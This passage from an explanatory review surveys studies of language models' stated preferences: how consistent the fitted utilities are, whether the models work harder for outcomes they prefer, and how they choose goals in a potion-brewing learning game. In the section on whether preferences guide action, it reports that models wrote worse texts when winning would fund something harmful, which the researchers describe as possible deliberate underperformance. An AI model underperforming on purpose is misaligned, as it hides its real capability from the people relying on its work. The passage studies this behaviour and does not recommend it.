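| GLM-4.5, base model (2025) | 10.1% | – |

The other set-ups, which used Nemotron-3-Super and Mistral Small (both tested in 2026), Ministral 3B (from late 2025) and Llama 3.1 8B (from 2024), had results between 58 and 74%. When Ajavi and colleagues showed the models two versions from the same sequence, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, but this ability didn't reliably carry over to comparisons with other outcomes.

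The largest GPT-5.4 model was less consistent than the Mini version, which goes against the claim that coherence grows with scale. Ajavi and colleagues also report that reasoning makes models more coherent. That holds for the three GPT-5.4 models and, by a small margin, for Claude Opus 4.6, but reasoning made GLM-4.5 less consistent.

These percentages count a sequence that never changes as a pass, so a model that picked the press outcome every time, however bad the version, would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6's rates were notably flat. With reasoning, it had the highest score of any set-up but the smallest share of sequences with a reliable upward trend, 58%. The GLM-4.5 base model had the lowest score, 10.1%, even though 87.4% of its sequences had such a trend. The researchers computed its rates from its exact probabilities, so even a tiny drop counted as a failure. Its score is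 still far above chance, because seven numbers in random order would rise all the way only once in 5,040 tries.

In this test, the models' choices therefore follow a general direction, but individual choices often contradict the models' own ordering. These contradictions were most common in questions about religion and personal freedom, and least common in questions about life and species. Ajavi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements among the people who wrote their training text. Andreas's small network did something similar when it learned from authors with incompatible beliefs.

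Related studies ask models to judge what a user would prefer. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs and Measuring their Alignment* (2025) finds that recent models can be very sensitive to how a prompt is worded and equally sensitive to the order of the options. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds that no single stable utility, measured in dollars, could reproduce a model's average judgments about a person described in the prompt. Both papers concern preferences that a model attributes to somebody else, so they bear only indirectly on Mazeika and colleagues' results. Mazeika and colleagues asked in both orders and averaged the answers, which removes the effect of order from the fitted utilities but doesn't make the model's individual choices depend on it any less.

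### Whether preferences guide action

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes that rank higher in their stated preferences. They used seven models from late 2025 and the first half of 2026: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Zhou and Ackerman first fitted utilities for each model, as Mazeika and colleagues did, over outcomes that included political policies and saving the lives of people of various nationalities and religions. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fit.

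Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, the model wrote one text for an outcome it had ranked high and another for an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of three other models compared the two texts without seeing the prompts.

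The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Larger differences in utility didn't change the result, and the models wrote no better to save 1,000 lives than they did for a competition with no prize. Letting them reason before writing didn't help with essays, the only task on which the researchers tried it.

The models could have been doing their best in every case, but other prompts changed the quality of their writing.

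| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| Prize the model prefers, instead of one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Prize that funds something harmful, instead of no prize | 40.5% |

Neither result requires the model to care about the outcome, because an appeal for effort works like any other instruction, and the "world-class" result is what one would expect if the model writes as the character in the prompt.

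The last row does suggest that consequences can matter. The models wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. Zhou and Ackerman say this looks like deliberate underperformance. It could also be a partial refusal, in which a model that has learned to avoid harmful requests writes worse whenever a prompt mentions harm. One could distinguish these explanations by testing whether the models write *better* when winning would prevent the harmful project.

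So a ranking can predict a model's choices very well without affecting its other behaviour. GPT-4o's apparent valuation of Japanese and American lives is therefore weak evidence that it would treat people differently in practice. But Zhou and Ackerman studied only writing quality, and an assistant might be expected to write as well as it can whatever the prize. A model's preferences might still matter when it has to choose between actions. In an earlier 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman cite, models' preferences matched their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

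### Choosing what to pursue

Some experiments let the model pick its own goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August et al., 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. The game then showed whether the recipe had worked. Nobody told the players which potion to choose or that there would be a test on all the recipes at the end.

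The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B, all released in 2025, and Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments. Each model played 50 times. People tended to learn one recipe after another and then practise them in turn. They succeeded in 40% of rounds and scored 64% on the final test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse on the test, because they mostly kept brewing potions they had already solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all the recipes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout.

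Claude's result may reflect its ability more than its goals, and it depended on the wording. Claude learned much better when Molinaro and colleagues replaced the potions with acrobatic moves and kept the structure of the game, but not when they used invented words instead. Most models also tended to pick the first potion in the list, which people did not do. GPT-5 had no such bias, and Qwen3 preferred potions later in the list. These order effects are hard to explain by any goal that concerns potions.

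Telling GPT-5 and Gemini to act like the human participants made little difference. When three of the models reasoned step by step before choosing, all three succeeded more often during the game, and GPT-5 and Qwen3 lost less of their advantage in the test.

Molinaro and colleagues tested whether models can substitute for people and found that they mostly can't. But a model can behave differently from people and still have a goal. A player who wants as many successes as possible does best by solving one potion and brewing it until the game ends. GPT-5's behaviour roughly fits that objective, while people's behaviour fits a wish to learn. Players also chose from a fixed list, so even the people weren't forming new goals in van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's sense.

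GPT-5's repetition also has a simpler possible explanation. The researchers added each choice to the prompt for the next round, and language models tend to continue patterns in their context. After thirty rounds of the same potion, a model is likely to choose it again, whether or not it wants anything. Changing the recipe halfway through the game would help distinguish pattern continuation from wanting to succeed. A model that wanted successes would look for the new recipe or switch to another potion it could brew, while one that was only continuing the pattern would keep mixing the old ingredients.
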